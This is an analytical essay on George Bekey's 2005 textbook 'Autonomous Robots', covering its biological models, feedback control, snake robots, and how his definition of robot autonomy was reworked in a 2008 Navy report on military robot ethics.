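# George Bekey's "Autonomous Robots" (2005) and its definition of robot autonomy

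## What kind of book is "Autonomous Robots", and what does it take from biology?

*Autonomous Robots: From Biological Inspiration to Implementation and Control* is a robotics textbook by George Bekey, an engineer at the University of Southern California. MIT Press published it in 2005. On the first page Bekey defines autonomy as the capability to operate in the real world without any form of external control for extended periods, and he takes living things as the model. In 2008 he and two philosophers used the definition in a report for the US Navy on the ethics of military robots.

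Bekey (1928–2024) came to robotics from control engineering. Born in Bratislava, he fled the Nazi invasion with his family in 1938, grew up in Bolivia and California, and joined USC in 1962. According to the engineering-history site ETHW's biography, *George A. Bekey*, he and his students first modelled how people drive in a single lane of traffic, and he built mathematical models of breathing and of human and animal gaits. In the abstract of a talk, *From Humble Beginnings to Global Prominence*, he described his career as "wanderings" from human-machine systems through hybrid analog-digital computing and biological control systems to robots. In 1966 he helped create the "Phony Pony", which Ballon and Yortsos, in *Memorial Tributes*, call the world's first four-legged walking machine. In 1977 he helped create a five-fingered robot hand. He gave up his full-time post in 2002, according to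 USC's *George Bekey*, and published the textbook three years later.

The book has 577 pages, with fifteen chapters and an appendix, and includes more than 300 robots, according to Penguin Random House. Bekey opens with an overview, *Autonomy and Control in Animals and Robots*, and discusses control in living things in chapter 2, before any hardware. Chapters 3 to 6 complete the background with sensors and motors, engineering control, software architectures, and learning. Chapters 7 to 13 cover robots that roll, walk, fly, swim or crawl, followed by arms, hands, teams of robots and humanoids. Chapter 14 is about how a robot works out where it is and finds its way, and chapter 15 is about the future. The appendix is an intuitive introduction to feedback control for readers new to it.

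### Starting from the animal

Iida (2007), a roboticist who reviewed the book for *Artificial Life*, says that Bekey's case studies generally begin with the mechanism behind something an animal does and then translate it into engineering terms. Bekey had already called robots "an imitation of life" in a short essay, *On autonomous robots* (1998), and USC Viterbi's *IEEE Gives Highest Robotics Honor to George Bekey* (2005) quotes him as finding robotics fascinating "because you learn so much about humans". He did not insist that robots copy biology, and many of those in the book have wheels, which he points out do not exist in nature.

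In an example from the opening chapter, a walking insect whose leg hits a rock pulls the leg back and lifts it higher to clear the obstacle. This is a reflex, a fast path from sensing to movement that bypasses the higher centres of the nervous system. The human knee jerk works the same way. The doctor's tap stretches a muscle, sense organs inside the muscle detect the stretch and signal the spinal cord, and the muscle contracts. To copy the insect, an engineer needs a way to detect contact at the leg and a rule that retracts and raises it. The machine can then get over rocks without any description of a rock. Bekey remarks that a walking machine with this reflex appears "intelligent" (the quotation marks are his).

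Behaviour-based control applies the same idea to the whole robot. Older methods required an accurate model of the robot's mechanics and a careful map of its surroundings, and they worked poorly when the surroundings changed. Rodney Brooks of MIT and others proposed that the robot should instead sense its surroundings and react at once with a suitable behaviour, such as avoiding an obstacle or following another robot. By the time Bekey wrote, designers had started adding planning and reasoning back to these reactions.

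The resulting control system has layers. At the bottom, the robot has to keep its motors from oscillating. Above that, it has to avoid collisions while it gathers objects or moves with a group, and the bottom layer must keep running at the same time. The top layer, high-level control, handles goals and limits, and Bekey places human input there. Commands pass down through the layers and feedback passes back up. Bekey also lists hierarchical organisation as a trait of biological control, so the layers have a counterpart in animals, with reflexes at the bottom and deliberation at the top.

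"Autonomous Robots" borrows more loosely from biology when it comes to sensors. Most robots detect obstacles by sending out ultrasound or laser light and picking up the reflection, roughly as a bat does with sound. Animals see with the brain as well as the eyes, so a robot with a camera also needs software that does some of the visual cortex's work, such as finding edges. Bekey acknowledges that robot sensors are far behind some animal senses. Some insects, for example, can smell a few molecules of a pheromone. But a robot with a Geiger counter can detect ionizing radiation, which no vertebrate can sense. A robot also has to track its battery voltage and the turning of its wheels, which have no equivalent in animals. Bekey compares the sensors in a robot's leg joints with the sense organs in muscles and tendons, but calls the analogy "gross at best".

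### Feedback, and what half a second does to it

Feedback control means correcting an action by measuring its result and comparing it with the intended result. Bekey's first example is power steering. The driver turns the steering wheel to set a direction, and a sensor measures where the front wheels point. The controller uses the difference between the two, called the error, to drive the motor that turns the wheels. In a good design, the motor pushes less as the wheels approach the set direction. Engineers call this negative feedback because the controller subtracts the measured direction from the set one.

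The minus sign only helps if the measurement arrives in time. Bekey imagines a driver dodging something in the road, who steers clockwise, then counterclockwise half a second later, and keeps repeating the pair. Suppose the loop does nothing to the signal except delay it by half a second. Bekey draws the outcome as a set of waveforms, but small whole numbers are easier to follow. Let $c_k$ be the driver's command at step $k$, with +1 for clockwise and −1 for counterclockwise, and let each step last half a second. What comes back at each step is just the previous error, so the new error is

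$$e_k = c_k - e_{k-1}, \qquad e_0 = 0.$$

| Time | Command | Feedback arriving | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.5 s | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| 1.0 s | +1 | −2 | +3 |
| 1.5 s | −1 | +3 | −4 |

At the second step the driver wants −1, but the signal coming back is half a second old and is still +1. Subtracting it gives −2, twice what the driver asked for. That −2 comes back just as the driver reverses again, and subtracting it adds 2 to the new command, so each correction makes the next swing bigger.

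If the driver stops and the command stays at zero from the fifth step on, the error flips between +4 and −4 indefinitely. If the loop also amplified the signal a little on each pass, the swings would keep growing with nobody touching the steering wheel. Bekey mentions this growing oscillation after the input has returned to zero, which is called instability. A loop that halved the signal on each pass would be safe. The same four commands would then produce errors of 1, −1.5, 1.75 and −1.875, and the error would stay below 2 in size however long the driver continued.

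Bekey admits that most robots of the time moved too slowly for any of this to matter, but he expected faster ones. In a footnote, he complains that models of robot dynamics are scarce partly because many computer science courses leave out differential equations. That may explain why he gave control theory so much room. However, Kevin Warwick, in *Due to questionable controls, automatons go on ice-cream attack* (Times Higher Education, 2006), thought the eleven unbroken pages on it had no connection with the rest of the book.

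Bekey then draws the animal's control loop next to the robot's. In the animal, the central nervous system supplies the command, the brain or some local circuit does the computing, and the body is controlled. He tells readers not to take the parallel too seriously. Human core temperature stays near 37°C, yet the body has no reference input, such as a thermostat setting, from which to subtract the measured temperature. The steering diagram begins with a command, so it does not describe how the body regulates temperature.

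Living control also differs from engineered control in being mostly nonlinear, so doubling the input need not double the response. Some bodily variables seem to oscillate slightly all the time, in what engineers call limit cycles, which would look like a fault in a steering system. Animals also change their own control systems as their surroundings change, whereas engineering systems, Bekey writes, "tend to be fixed and nonadaptive". This last difference probably matters most for a definition of autonomy that takes living things as its prototypes, since adapting is a large part of how an animal survives unattended.

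### Snakes and their spinal cords

Snake robots borrow successfully from biology. Bekey introduces them in chapter 1 and returns to them in chapter 7. A snake, or an eel-like fish such as the lamprey, moves by contracting its muscles in sequence along the spine, so that each segment bends in turn. Biologists attribute the rhythm to central pattern generators in the spinal cord. *Central pattern generators for locomotion control in animals and robots* (2008) defines these as neural circuits that turn a simple input signal into coordinated rhythmic signals for many muscles. To copy this movement, a robot snake needs a body of many segments and a control sequence that moves them smoothly in order. Kevin Dowling's snake at Carnegie Mellon University, one of Bekey's examples, had ten segments that could each bend in two directions, and a television camera at the front.

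Roboticists still build snake robots this way. One example is COBRA, an eleven-jointed robot at Northeastern University. *Enabling Autonomous Navigation in a Snake Robot through Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2025) describes a design in which each joint has its own mathematical oscillator, with a phase (where the joint is in its cycle) and an amplitude (how far it swings). Neighbouring oscillators influence each other's phase, and a wave travels down the body. In *Autonomous Whole-body Loco-manipulation Using a Snake Robot*, Salagame, Noyes and colleagues (2026) used a pattern generator to make COBRA sidewind up to an object and push it to a goal. Their basic controller adjusts one steering number, the difference in sideways swing between the two halves of the body. The generator then computes the joint movements, so the controller doesn't have to plan all eleven at every moment. COBRA was less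 independent in these trials than a real snake, because a motion-capture system supplied its position and the object's.

Bekey wrote that a snake's movements "are assumed to be" under the control of pattern generators, and the caution was sensible, because the generators turn out to be only part of the story. Yasui, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Multisensory feedback makes swimming circuits robust against spinal transection*, studied what the senses add, using simulations, a robot and live eels. Each segment of their model fish has an oscillator whose phase $\phi_i$ advances at the rate

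$$\dot{\phi}_i = 2\pi f_i + g_{c,i} + g_{p,i} + g_{s,i}.$$

The first term is the segment's own rhythm. The others are the influence of neighbouring oscillators and feedback from pressure on the skin and from the stretching of the body. A researcher can switch these terms off one at a time in a model or a robot, which is very hard to do in a moving animal.

In water, pressure and stretch feedback worked well together and started the swimming rhythm quickly. On dry ground scattered with pegs, the model could push itself forward with stretch feedback but not with pressure feedback alone. The team also confirmed that an eel can swim shortly after its spinal cord is completely cut. Their model reproduced this when the oscillators beyond the cut kept beating by themselves and stretch feedback coordinated the two halves of the body. Building an artificial fish thus led to a possible explanation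 of the eel's toughness, though it has not yet been demonstrated.

### Iida's review, and the pages on danger

Iida most valued this use of robots in Bekey's book, as a way to find out how animals work. He calls the approach "understanding by building" and counts the book as a milestone in a tradition that goes back to Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby, two founders of cybernetics. To reproduce an animal's behaviour in a machine, a researcher has to decide which parts of the mechanism matter, and building the machine then raises questions that theory alone does not. Iida quotes a passage in which Bekey distinguishes machine learning, which takes place in a computer, from robot learning, which requires interactions with the world. Iida also liked the arrangement of the chapters, which follows what roboticists work on, including legged and humanoid machines that did not yet have an industrial use.

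Iida thought that readers who care most about concepts may come away unsatisfied, and he gives two examples of problems that Bekey mentions only briefly. The grounding problem is how the symbols inside a machine come to stand for things in the world, and the frame problem is how a machine can tell what an action leaves unchanged without checking everything it knows. Iida also wanted Bekey to discuss the lack of hardware for a machine that could look after itself in a complex, changing environment over an extended period. Bekey concedes something close to this in chapter 1, where he says that most robots of the day could not survive and do useful work for long outside highly structured settings. But he gives it only a paragraph before moving on to the progress he expects.

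Iida's remaining complaint is that Bekey leaves the potential dangers of robotics to the end instead of discussing them together with its research challenges. "The Potential Dangers of Robotics" is section 15.9, in the last chapter, and starts on page 516. In chapter 1, Bekey does say that high-level control must keep robots from harming people, and he paraphrases Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as the rules it would enforce. He also wonders whether robots might one day be intelligent enough to refuse to obey, and refers the reader to chapter 15. Still, Iida notes that each of the chapters on particular kinds of robot can stand alone, so a student could take a course on walking or grasping from this book and never reach the section on dangers. Bekey later returned to the subject at greater length in *Robot Ethics* (2012), which he published with Patrick Lin and Keith Abney, and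 Ballon and Yortsos call him an early proponent of robot ethics.

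## What does Bekey mean by autonomy?

In the first section of *Autonomy and Control in Animals and Robots*, Bekey calls a system autonomous if it is "capable of operating in the real-world environment" and does so "without any form of external control for extended periods of time". He explains only some of these words, so readers must infer much of his meaning from the examples that follow.

Seven years earlier, in a short essay on autonomous robots, Bekey did not define autonomy. He described a robot as a machine that senses, thinks and acts, then listed the problems of having a body: friction, heat, noisy measurements, parts that break, and changing surroundings. "These, then, are the features of autonomous robots," he wrote. He set no condition about outside control or how long a robot should last. The closest he came was a remark that his laboratory's colony of ground and flying robots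 should need little outside supervision.

The conditions Bekey added in 2005 were already familiar to roboticists. Barandiaran writes in *Behavioral Adaptive Autonomy. A milestone on the Alife route to AI?* that "autonomous robotics" had stood since the 1990s for a set of engineering constraints, including no remote control, no outside energy supply, no human help with the task, and real-time responses in the real world. Bekey's definition covers most of these but leaves out energy, which matters when he discusses a robot with a battery.

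### The four clauses

Bekey uses "capable of operating" to mean that the system performs some function or task, though not necessarily the one its builder intended. He also counts unexpected, "emergent" behaviour, which nobody designed but which arises as the robot's parts and surroundings interact, and he expects more of it as machines become more complex. A cleaning robot that keeps circling the same table leg is therefore still operating. The clause is vague about when odd behaviour becomes a breakdown. A recent textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), more strictly defines robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive the environment and act in pursuit of the robot's objectives without direct external guidance. The circling robot would do badly by that definition because it isn't getting the floor clean.

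The phrase "in the real world" excludes creatures that exist only in computer simulations. It is less clear how much people may simplify a robot's surroundings. A factory is a real environment, but its engineers can make sure that every part arrives in the same place. Bekey says that robots can survive and do useful work for long periods if their surroundings are stable enough and the disturbances mild. Almost any machine could do this in a room that had been prepared carefully enough, but its success would be partly due to the people who prepared the room.

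The words "without any form of external control" clearly exclude a machine that a person steers by joystick. But Bekey does not say whether "any form" includes giving the robot a new destination every hour, or programming its rules before it starts. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) acknowledge that the notion of external control is vague. Gammelli and colleagues avoid some of this vagueness by excluding only "direct" guidance.

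Bekey doesn't specify how long "extended periods" are. The phrase presumably excludes a machine that can operate alone for only a few seconds, but he doesn't say what ends a period, which could be a flat battery, a jammed wheel or an order from a person. Gammelli and colleagues set no minimum time, so a robot that acts alone for ten seconds could qualify as autonomous under their definition. Bekey's requirement seems useful even without a number, since a machine that must operate for longer has to cope with more of the things that can go wrong.

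### Why an animal passes and a rock fails

Bekey concludes from his definition that "living systems are the prototypes of autonomous systems". Living things survive for long periods in changing surroundings and maintain their internal structures and processes. They find what they need to live on, show a variety of behaviors, such as feeding, foraging and mating, and adapt within limits.

This description requires much more than the definition does. None of the definition's four clauses mentions food, self-maintenance or adaptation, which matter, if at all, only through the time requirement. An animal that cannot eat or heal eventually stops operating, so the definition requires much of what living things can do if the period is a year, and almost none of it if the period is an hour. Because the definition doesn't specify the period, it leaves open how much like an animal an autonomous robot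 has to be.

Bekey uses a rock as a counterexample. He grants that a rock exists in the world without external control, and it lasts longer than any animal, but it isn't autonomous because it does nothing. Lodwich (2016), in the opinion piece *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy*, comes close to the opposite conclusion. He treats autonomy as a system's ability to maintain its structure in a changing environment, so even a rock could qualify, since the forces between its atoms hold it together. Bekey also lists maintaining internal structure among the traits of living things, so he needs the emphasis on behaviour to exclude the rock. Lodwich's observation that a broken leg heals but a crushed rock doesn't would also help exclude it.

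A thermostat, which Bekey does not discuss, is a harder case for his definition than a rock. It measures the temperature of a real house and switches the heating on and off for years without anyone directing it. It satisfies the four clauses better than most robots do, unless setting the dial counts as external control.

Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, show that many definitions have this weakness. They separate behavioural autonomy, which concerns how a system acts in its surroundings, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns whether the system produces and sustains itself, as a living cell does. Behavioural definitions cover both robots and animals, but many machines meet them almost trivially. Constitutive definitions are more precise but excluded every robot of the time. Bekey's four clauses are behavioural. His account of living things is partly constitutive, because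 it includes maintaining their own internal structures. He moves from one to the other within a paragraph and does not say which a robot has to satisfy.

### What counts as a robot

Bekey defines a robot separately, as "a machine that senses, thinks, and acts". It needs sensors, some processing that imitates aspects of cognition, and actuators, such as motors, that exert force on the world. He calls this definition very broad, and it covers machines of about a cubic centimetre as well as robot planes, submersibles and humanoids. The thinking can be minimal, since he says that reactive behaviours, such as reflexes, need no deep cognitive ability. But he adds that a robot needs on-board intelligence to perform significant tasks autonomously. Being a robot is thus different from being autonomous, and Bekey speaks of robots with varying degrees of autonomy.

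Bekey's definition excludes software agents, which he calls "softbots", because they have no actuators and so cannot push anything or move through the world. In 1998 he had made the same distinction by calling robots "embodied agents", though he expected it to become fuzzier as both kinds of agent grew more intelligent.

Early factory arms fail Bekey's definition of a robot for a different reason, which is that they had no sensors. A master painter would move the arm's spray gun along the right path once, and the machine would record the movement and repeat it exactly. Whether such an arm was autonomous is less clear, because his definition of autonomy applies to "systems" of any kind and the arm could go on painting with nobody directing it. To exclude it, one has to treat the recorded path as external control, or say that a factory is too orderly to count as the real world. In 1998 Bekey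 simply stated that manufacturing arms "are not autonomous agents", even if they could adapt a little, but in 2005 he wrote that cameras and computers allowed the newer arms some autonomy.

### Bekey's own cases

The opening chapter includes verdicts on several kinds of robot, which give a better idea of how he used the word in practice.

| Case | What it does by itself | What people provide | Bekey's verdict |
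|---|---|---|---|
| Most robots of 2005 | Useful work for long periods, if conditions are stable | Highly structured surroundings | Not fully autonomous |
| Robot soccer teams | Play the match | A structured competition | Fully autonomous while playing |
| Honda's P-series humanoids | Repeat the movements of walking or climbing stairs | Commands from a remote station | Not very autonomous |
| Roomba vacuum cleaner | Cleans a room | The start, the room size and recharging | Fully autonomous once started |

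Bekey says most robots are not fully autonomous because they depend on highly structured situations. Yet he credits the soccer teams that competed in RoboCup, an international tournament, with full autonomy during play, even though a soccer match is also a structured situation. He seems to be judging the teams relative to the game, which is reasonable, but his definition refers to the real world in general.

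Honda's P-series robots were two-legged walking machines about two metres tall. An operator ran them from a complex remote control station, but once the operator had started them walking forward or climbing stairs, they repeated the movements on their own. In 1998 Bekey wrote that the Honda robot introduced in 1996 could walk up and down stairs "autonomously". In the 2005 textbook he calls the P-series tele-operated and not very autonomous. Both descriptions can be true, because the 1998 one covers a single activity, while the textbook's covers the robot as a whole, including the person who decides where it goes. The textbook's definition of autonomy fits the later description better, since it rules out any form of external control.

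Bekey uses the word "autonomous" most generously for the Roomba, a small round vacuum cleaner that the American company iRobot began selling in 2002. The owner switches it on and selects a small, medium or large room, and Bekey calls it "fully autonomous thereafter". It moves in a widening spiral until it reaches a wall, then follows the wall. Touch sensors make it change direction when it bumps into a chair leg, and it stops at the top of a staircase.

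Bekey gives the Roomba's battery life as about an hour and a half, but iRobot told owners in a support booklet that running time depended on the floor surface and could be as short as about 60 minutes a charge. According to *Firm hopes this robot will really clean up*, a newspaper report on the first model, the Roomba could not tell when it had finished, so the owner had to switch it off or let the battery run down. Recharging took all night. With one charge a day, the robot would work at most about 6 per cent of the time.

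If the Roomba meets the 2005 definition, an "extended period" can be only about an hour, a far weaker standard than living things meet. A foraging animal finds its own food, whereas the Roomba relies on its owner for electricity. It also cannot repair itself. Iida's complaint that the hardware for long, self-sufficient operation did not yet exist applies fully to the Roomba. It does work independently during one task, in a room that mostly stays unchanged. This was a real advance for a household machine, but the animals Bekey describes are also independent between tasks.

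One could defend him by saying that autonomy comes in degrees. Froese and colleagues take this view, following the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Bekey often writes as if he shares it. In that case the Roomba has modest autonomy, much less than a fox, so "fully autonomous" is the wrong phrase for it.

### Human input at the top

Bekey notes that autonomy and control appear to contradict each other because control seems to involve human intervention. He answers by distinguishing levels of control. Low-level control is "clearly autonomous". Intermediate-level control is generally autonomous in mobile robots but may take some human input. People are involved at the top level, although he expected autonomy to increase there too.

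Bekey also brings in Asimov's laws at the top level. In his paraphrase, a robot should never harm a human being. It should obey human beings unless that would break the rule against harm, and it should not harm another robot unless one of the other rules requires it. Bekey omits Asimov's own third law, that a robot must protect its own existence, which is odd because his model of autonomy is an animal that survives.

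Taken literally, the 2005 definition means that a robot is not autonomous while a person is changing its goals, because that is external control and Bekey excluded "any form" of it. He could reply that autonomy applies to each level of control separately, so a robot might be autonomous in how it walks but controlled in where it goes. His remarks about low-level control suggest this view, but his definition is about whole systems.

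The word "capable" supports a better reading of the definition, in which a robot can accept human input and still be autonomous, provided that it can carry on when none arrives. A sheepdog, for example, may take orders from a shepherd all morning and still be able to manage without them in the afternoon. A machine that is helpless as soon as its radio link fails would not qualify. This reading also counts animals as autonomous, which Bekey certainly wanted.

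However, it weakens his answer on safety. If preventing harm depends on human input, a robot loses that protection when it runs alone. A rule against harming people could be built into the robot's software and work with nobody present, but a rule to obey people needs someone to give the orders. Bekey puts both rules under high-level control without distinguishing them.

### Warwick's missiles

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading University, discussed Bekey's definitions in his 2006 review of the book for Times Higher Education. He wrote that "robot" and "autonomy" are hard to define, and that Bekey had "successfully walked a tightrope" in finding definitions that covered everything. His biggest criticism was that Bekey was too optimistic about robots. The definitions included military machines, among them autonomous fighter planes such as the X-36 and even missiles, yet Bekey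 wanted Asimov's laws to govern robots. Warwick wrote that programming a missile not to harm humans would defeat its purpose.

The X-36, an experimental aircraft built at 28 per cent of the size of a possible future fighter, is a poor example of autonomy because it fails the definition's clause on external control. NASA's *X-36 Tailless Fighter Agility Research Aircraft* describes a pilot flying it from a ground station with the help of a video camera in its nose. NASA counted this as an advantage because it avoided the expense and risk of autonomous flight control. Much of the low-level control was automated, since the aircraft was unstable in two axes and needed a computerised system to steady it, but the pilot directed it throughout a typical flight of 35 to 45 minutes.

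Warwick's argument about missiles is stronger. A cruise missile that guides itself to a target has sensors, processing and actuators, and it may need no further direction after launch. A long-range one can fly for more than an hour, about as long as a Roomba cleans. The 2005 definition does not clearly exclude such a missile, because Bekey allows a system to perform any function its creator intended, which would include destroying a target.

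Warwick is less fair to Bekey on Asimov's laws. He says Bekey suggests that all such robots "will be programmed" to comply with them. Bekey actually wrote that some form of high-level control "is required" to ensure that robots do no harm, and he wrote each of his three rules as something a robot "should" do. He stated a requirement without predicting that manufacturers or armies would meet it, so a missile that kills people breaks the requirement but doesn't prove him wrong.

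Warwick's other example, a robot lawnmower, raises a more serious problem for Bekey's first rule. He found it hard to see how anyone could build a machine that cuts grass but could never hurt a person. To follow a rule against harm, a robot has to recognise people and foresee what its actions will do to them. The Roomba, according to the newspaper, could not tell a gum wrapper from an engagement ring. It could stop at a staircase because its designers had given it a sensor for that one danger. Bekey's rule covers every danger to every person, and in the opening chapter he gives no method for turning it into software.

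If robots must never harm people, either nobody should build armed robots or the rule needs an exception for war. Bekey does not choose between these options when he discusses the missile. He was well aware of armed robots. Warwick quotes his reason for leaving full-size robotic aircraft out of the book, that they were "intended purely for combat operations", and his prediction of unpiloted vehicles "bringing death and destruction to remote locations".

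## How did the definition change when it was applied to military robots?

Before he worked on robots, and soon after his doctorate, Bekey built a computer at a Los Angeles aerospace company to simulate the flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile. In *Robots and Ethics*, a 2010 interview with the Austrian defence ministry, he recalled that he then largely avoided military systems until he sought robotics funding and found that much of it came from the US Defense Department. The National Science Foundation paid for most of his research, but in the 1990s he also took several large defence contracts and grants, which supported his laboratory and doctoral students. He became "increasingly uncomfortable" with the work. He added that he was not directly criticising the US military, since he thought countries needed defences.

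Bekey joined a committee on robot ethics in a professional society for engineers. He also read a news item about Patrick Lin, a philosopher who had recently joined California Polytechnic State University and was interested in the ethics of nanotechnology and robotics. Bekey contacted Lin, and they wrote a proposal, which the Office of Naval Research funded after weighing it against many others. The office was part of the same department whose funding had made Bekey uneasy.

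Lin and two colleagues wrote that they wanted to help guide research on autonomous military robots responsibly, not "encumber" it. Congress had already set deadlines of 2010 for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned and 2015 for a third of ground combat vehicles. Yet the Defense Department's long-range plan for unmanned systems did not contain the word "ethics", and the three feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food. They asked only that robots behave better than human soldiers, particularly by committing fewer war crimes, and saw no need for a moratorium. They discussed the worry that armed forces might use ethicists as cover for going ahead regardless. They answered that this would be easy to spot, though perhaps too late, and that one might measure an organisation's commitment by how much it spends on ethics research, a test that suited them because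 they had a Navy grant.

### The programmer objection

In Appendix A, Lin and colleagues begin with the 2005 definition, which they credit to Bekey. They say it follows that a machine under full remote control is not autonomous, and neither is a laptop, which needs a person's input. They then object that an autonomous robot is a computer with sensors and motors, and like a laptop it runs a program that somebody wrote. If writing the program counts as external control, no robot is autonomous. The same problem arises when one program writes another, because there is still a human author further back.

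They compare this to a familiar argument against free will, which holds that we are not responsible for our actions if all of them have earlier causes for which we are not responsible. Without trying to refute the argument, they stipulate that artificial autonomy is possible, and that a machine can have it even if its program and surroundings determine everything it does. They exempt designers and programmers from the causal chain, so their influence does not count as external control.

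Bekey's book offers a better reason for the exemption than simply stipulating it. An animal does not choose its reflexes or design its nervous system. If the origin of a control system counted as external control, animals, which are Bekey's model for autonomous robots, would not be autonomous either.

The appendix then summarizes the idea by describing an autonomous robot as one that can choose some actions without a human determining them, "at least not at a design or programming level". This wording is slightly wrong because, taken literally, it excludes the programmed robots that the exemption has just allowed. The authors presumably meant that no human determines the actions except at that level.

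The 2008 definition keeps all the clauses of the 2005 one and adds two qualifiers after "external control". The first, "once the machine is activated", sets a starting time. Anything people do before then, such as writing the software or setting the room size on a Roomba, no longer counts as external control. In an army, this applies to orders as well as engineering. Lin and colleagues expect that someone will have to program each mission's rules of engagement, the orders on when and how to fight, into the robot. Under the 2008 definition, a commander who has these rules loaded before activation exercises no external control by doing so, even though the rules settle much of what the robot does.

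The qualifier does not quite match the reasoning behind it, because it refers to a period of time, while the reasoning is about exempting certain people. An engineer who sends new software to a robot already on patrol is a programmer, but acts after activation. This counts as external control under the definition's wording, but the reasoning for the exemption suggests that it isn't.

The second qualifier, "at least in some areas of operation", allows a machine to be partly autonomous. "Areas" could mean places or functions. The examples in the appendix, such as navigation, suggest functions, although the authors also discuss confining armed robots to "kill boxes", zones of heavy fighting from which civilians have presumably fled. Either way, the requirement is now much weaker, because a machine qualifies if it does one thing by itself for long enough. The authors accept that every robot has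 some autonomy by their definition, which makes "autonomous robot" redundant. They keep the phrase for robots with more autonomy than usual.

### The Predator, the toy car and the laptop

The Predator, an armed US Air Force aircraft, illustrates the second qualifier. Lin and colleagues write that it could navigate to a set of coordinates on its own, but that a remote operator in Nevada or Germany made the final decision to release its missiles. On a strict reading of the 2005 definition, the Predator was not autonomous, because a person controlled part of what it did. Under the 2008 definition, it was autonomous in navigation.

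A remote-controlled toy car meets neither version of the definition, because the child makes every decision. The paper on military robots uses this example to argue that many toys would count as robots under the Defense Department's definition of an unmanned vehicle, which covers powered vehicles with no human operator aboard, whether they run autonomously or remotely.

The laptop is a harder case. It fails the definition because it waits for a user, but the authors also imagine a computer running an avatar, a character in a virtual world that acts with nobody directing it. They say this is at least semi-autonomous by popular standards, and ask how to adjust the definition to include it. Yet the adjusted definition still requires operation in the "real-world environment", the clause that excluded simulated creatures in 2005. The avatar acts in a virtual world, even though the laptop running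 it is in the real one.

### Hew's clock and the land mine

In a footnote, Lin and colleagues consider a rival definition of autonomy from Patrick Hew, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation. Hew measured autonomy by how long a system runs before it checks back with a human. By this measure, a fully remote-controlled machine has no autonomy because it depends on a person at every moment, while an armed land mine has infinite autonomy because it never checks back.

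The measure is attractive because it gives a number, which Bekey's definition does not. The 2008 report describes a Boeing underwater vehicle that hunts for mines and can survey the sea floor for up to 60 hours. If it did this without contacting anyone, Hew's measure would give it about 60 hours, compared with roughly one for a Roomba. The measure could also give a separate figure for each function, so the Predator would score well in navigation and zero in firing.

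The authors grant that the measure may be useful in technical discussions but reject it for ethics, because they think ethical problems come from a system's ability to make choices that people did not foresee or want. They also find it legally and ethically incoherent to call an unthinking object such as a mine or a toaster autonomous.

Their discussion of land mines weakens the first reason. In chapter 7 they attribute the general ban on mines to the lack of "eyes on target", meaning that nobody knows whom the explosion will harm. Hew's measure reflects much the same fact, since nobody gets a chance to intervene. A mine is an ethical problem because it has no judgement and no person exercises any when it explodes. The second reason conflicts with chapter 2, where they write that mines "may be considered as autonomous", although mines are not robots.

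Chapter 2 is right if the 2008 definition is taken literally. An armed mine detects weight in real ground, nobody directs it once it is active, and it can remain dangerous for years. The only doubtful word is "operate". A waiting mine is already doing its job, just as a smoke alarm is working on nights when there is no fire, so it differs from Bekey's rock even before it explodes.

Lin and colleagues exclude the mine through their separate definition of a robot, which is stricter than Bekey's. It requires a robot to be a powered machine and to think "in a deliberative, non-mechanical sense". They argue that a pressure switch doesn't do this, and that anyone who called a mine a robot would have to call a trip wire one too. They also imply that a machine doesn't act in the required sense if all it does is blow itself up. A future "smart" mine could be a robot if it distinguished between targets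 and exerted force other than by destroying itself.

However, the authors' idea of "thinking" includes some degree of autonomy, or decision-making free of external controllers, that gives a machine the appearance of deliberation. Their footnote on Hew allows autonomy only to things that think. If each requires the other, neither can settle the case of the mine. The only criterion left is the appearance of deliberation, which depends on the observer.

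In 2010 Bekey loosened the requirement. He said that "thinks" was purposely vague and covered everything from a simple yes-or-no decision to the imitation of human intelligence. A pressure switch makes something like a yes-or-no decision, but he still expected a robot to process information with its own computing resources, which probably excludes the simplest mines, though narrowly. He also saw no use in separating "intelligent ammunition" from robots, whereas the 2008 report had excluded the cruise missiles and torpedoes of the day. Warwick's missile, which did not count as a robot under the 2008 definition, therefore apparently counted as one again.

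*The Blind Spot in Robot-Enabled Warfare*, an article in an Australian Army journal, goes further and argues that improvised explosive devices are robots. According to the article, Western armies refused to see this and so failed to notice that their enemies were already fighting with robots. It looks for a remedy in how people supervise robots, a question that people tend to neglect when they argue over whether a bomb thinks.

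Hew also asks, in *The Generation of Situational Awareness within Autonomous Systems*, whether a system has enough awareness for autonomy in the situation at hand. This suggests a way to assess the mine without relying on the word "thinks". A mine that detects only weight can register that something is there but can't distinguish a soldier from a child. It would run alone for a very long time despite being badly equipped to do so. That description is closer to what worries people about mines than an infinite score or a refusal to score them.

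### Bacteria at the bottom

In another footnote in the appendix, Lin and colleagues move far from the textbook's biology. They suggest a spectrum of autonomy that starts with "unthinking automatons", such as bacteria and simple organisms. Children, some animals and some robots are semi-autonomous and fall in the middle, and fully autonomous moral agents are at the top.

Bekey took living things as his model of autonomy, and a bacterium has most of the traits he chose them for. It also survives without anyone looking after it. The 2008 scale still ranks it below the Predator drone, which needs a ground crew, because the scale measures deliberation, whereas Bekey had mostly described self-maintenance. Other animals no longer serve as models either. According to chapter 7 of the 2008 report, we don't know whether any species besides humans is capable of "full autonomy", which in that chapter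 includes free will.

None of this appears in the 2008 definition itself, which does not mention deliberation. A bacterium fails it only by not being a machine.

Self-preservation, previously a mark of autonomy, also became a possible hazard. The 2008 report discusses the roboticist Ronald Arkin's suggestion that armed robots could be more careful than soldiers because they don't need an instinct for self-preservation. A robot could hold its fire at the risk of its own destruction, which is hard for a frightened person to do. But the report also says that a robot perhaps ought to be able to defend itself, since it may be worth between $100,000 and several million dollars and an enemy might capture and reprogram it.

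The report still draws on biology. Chapter 2 describes the wheeled "tortoises" that the physiologist W. Grey Walter built around 1950, which sought or avoided light and could recharge their own batteries, something the first Roomba could not do. Chapter 3 considers evolution and the moral development of children as models for teaching robots right from wrong, whereas Bekey had earlier borrowed reflexes and gaits. This change of interest was reasonable, since the Navy wanted to know what an armed machine would decide to do. But the report credits the definition to Bekey without mentioning that its original model was a living thing.

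### What the report sets aside, and what comes back

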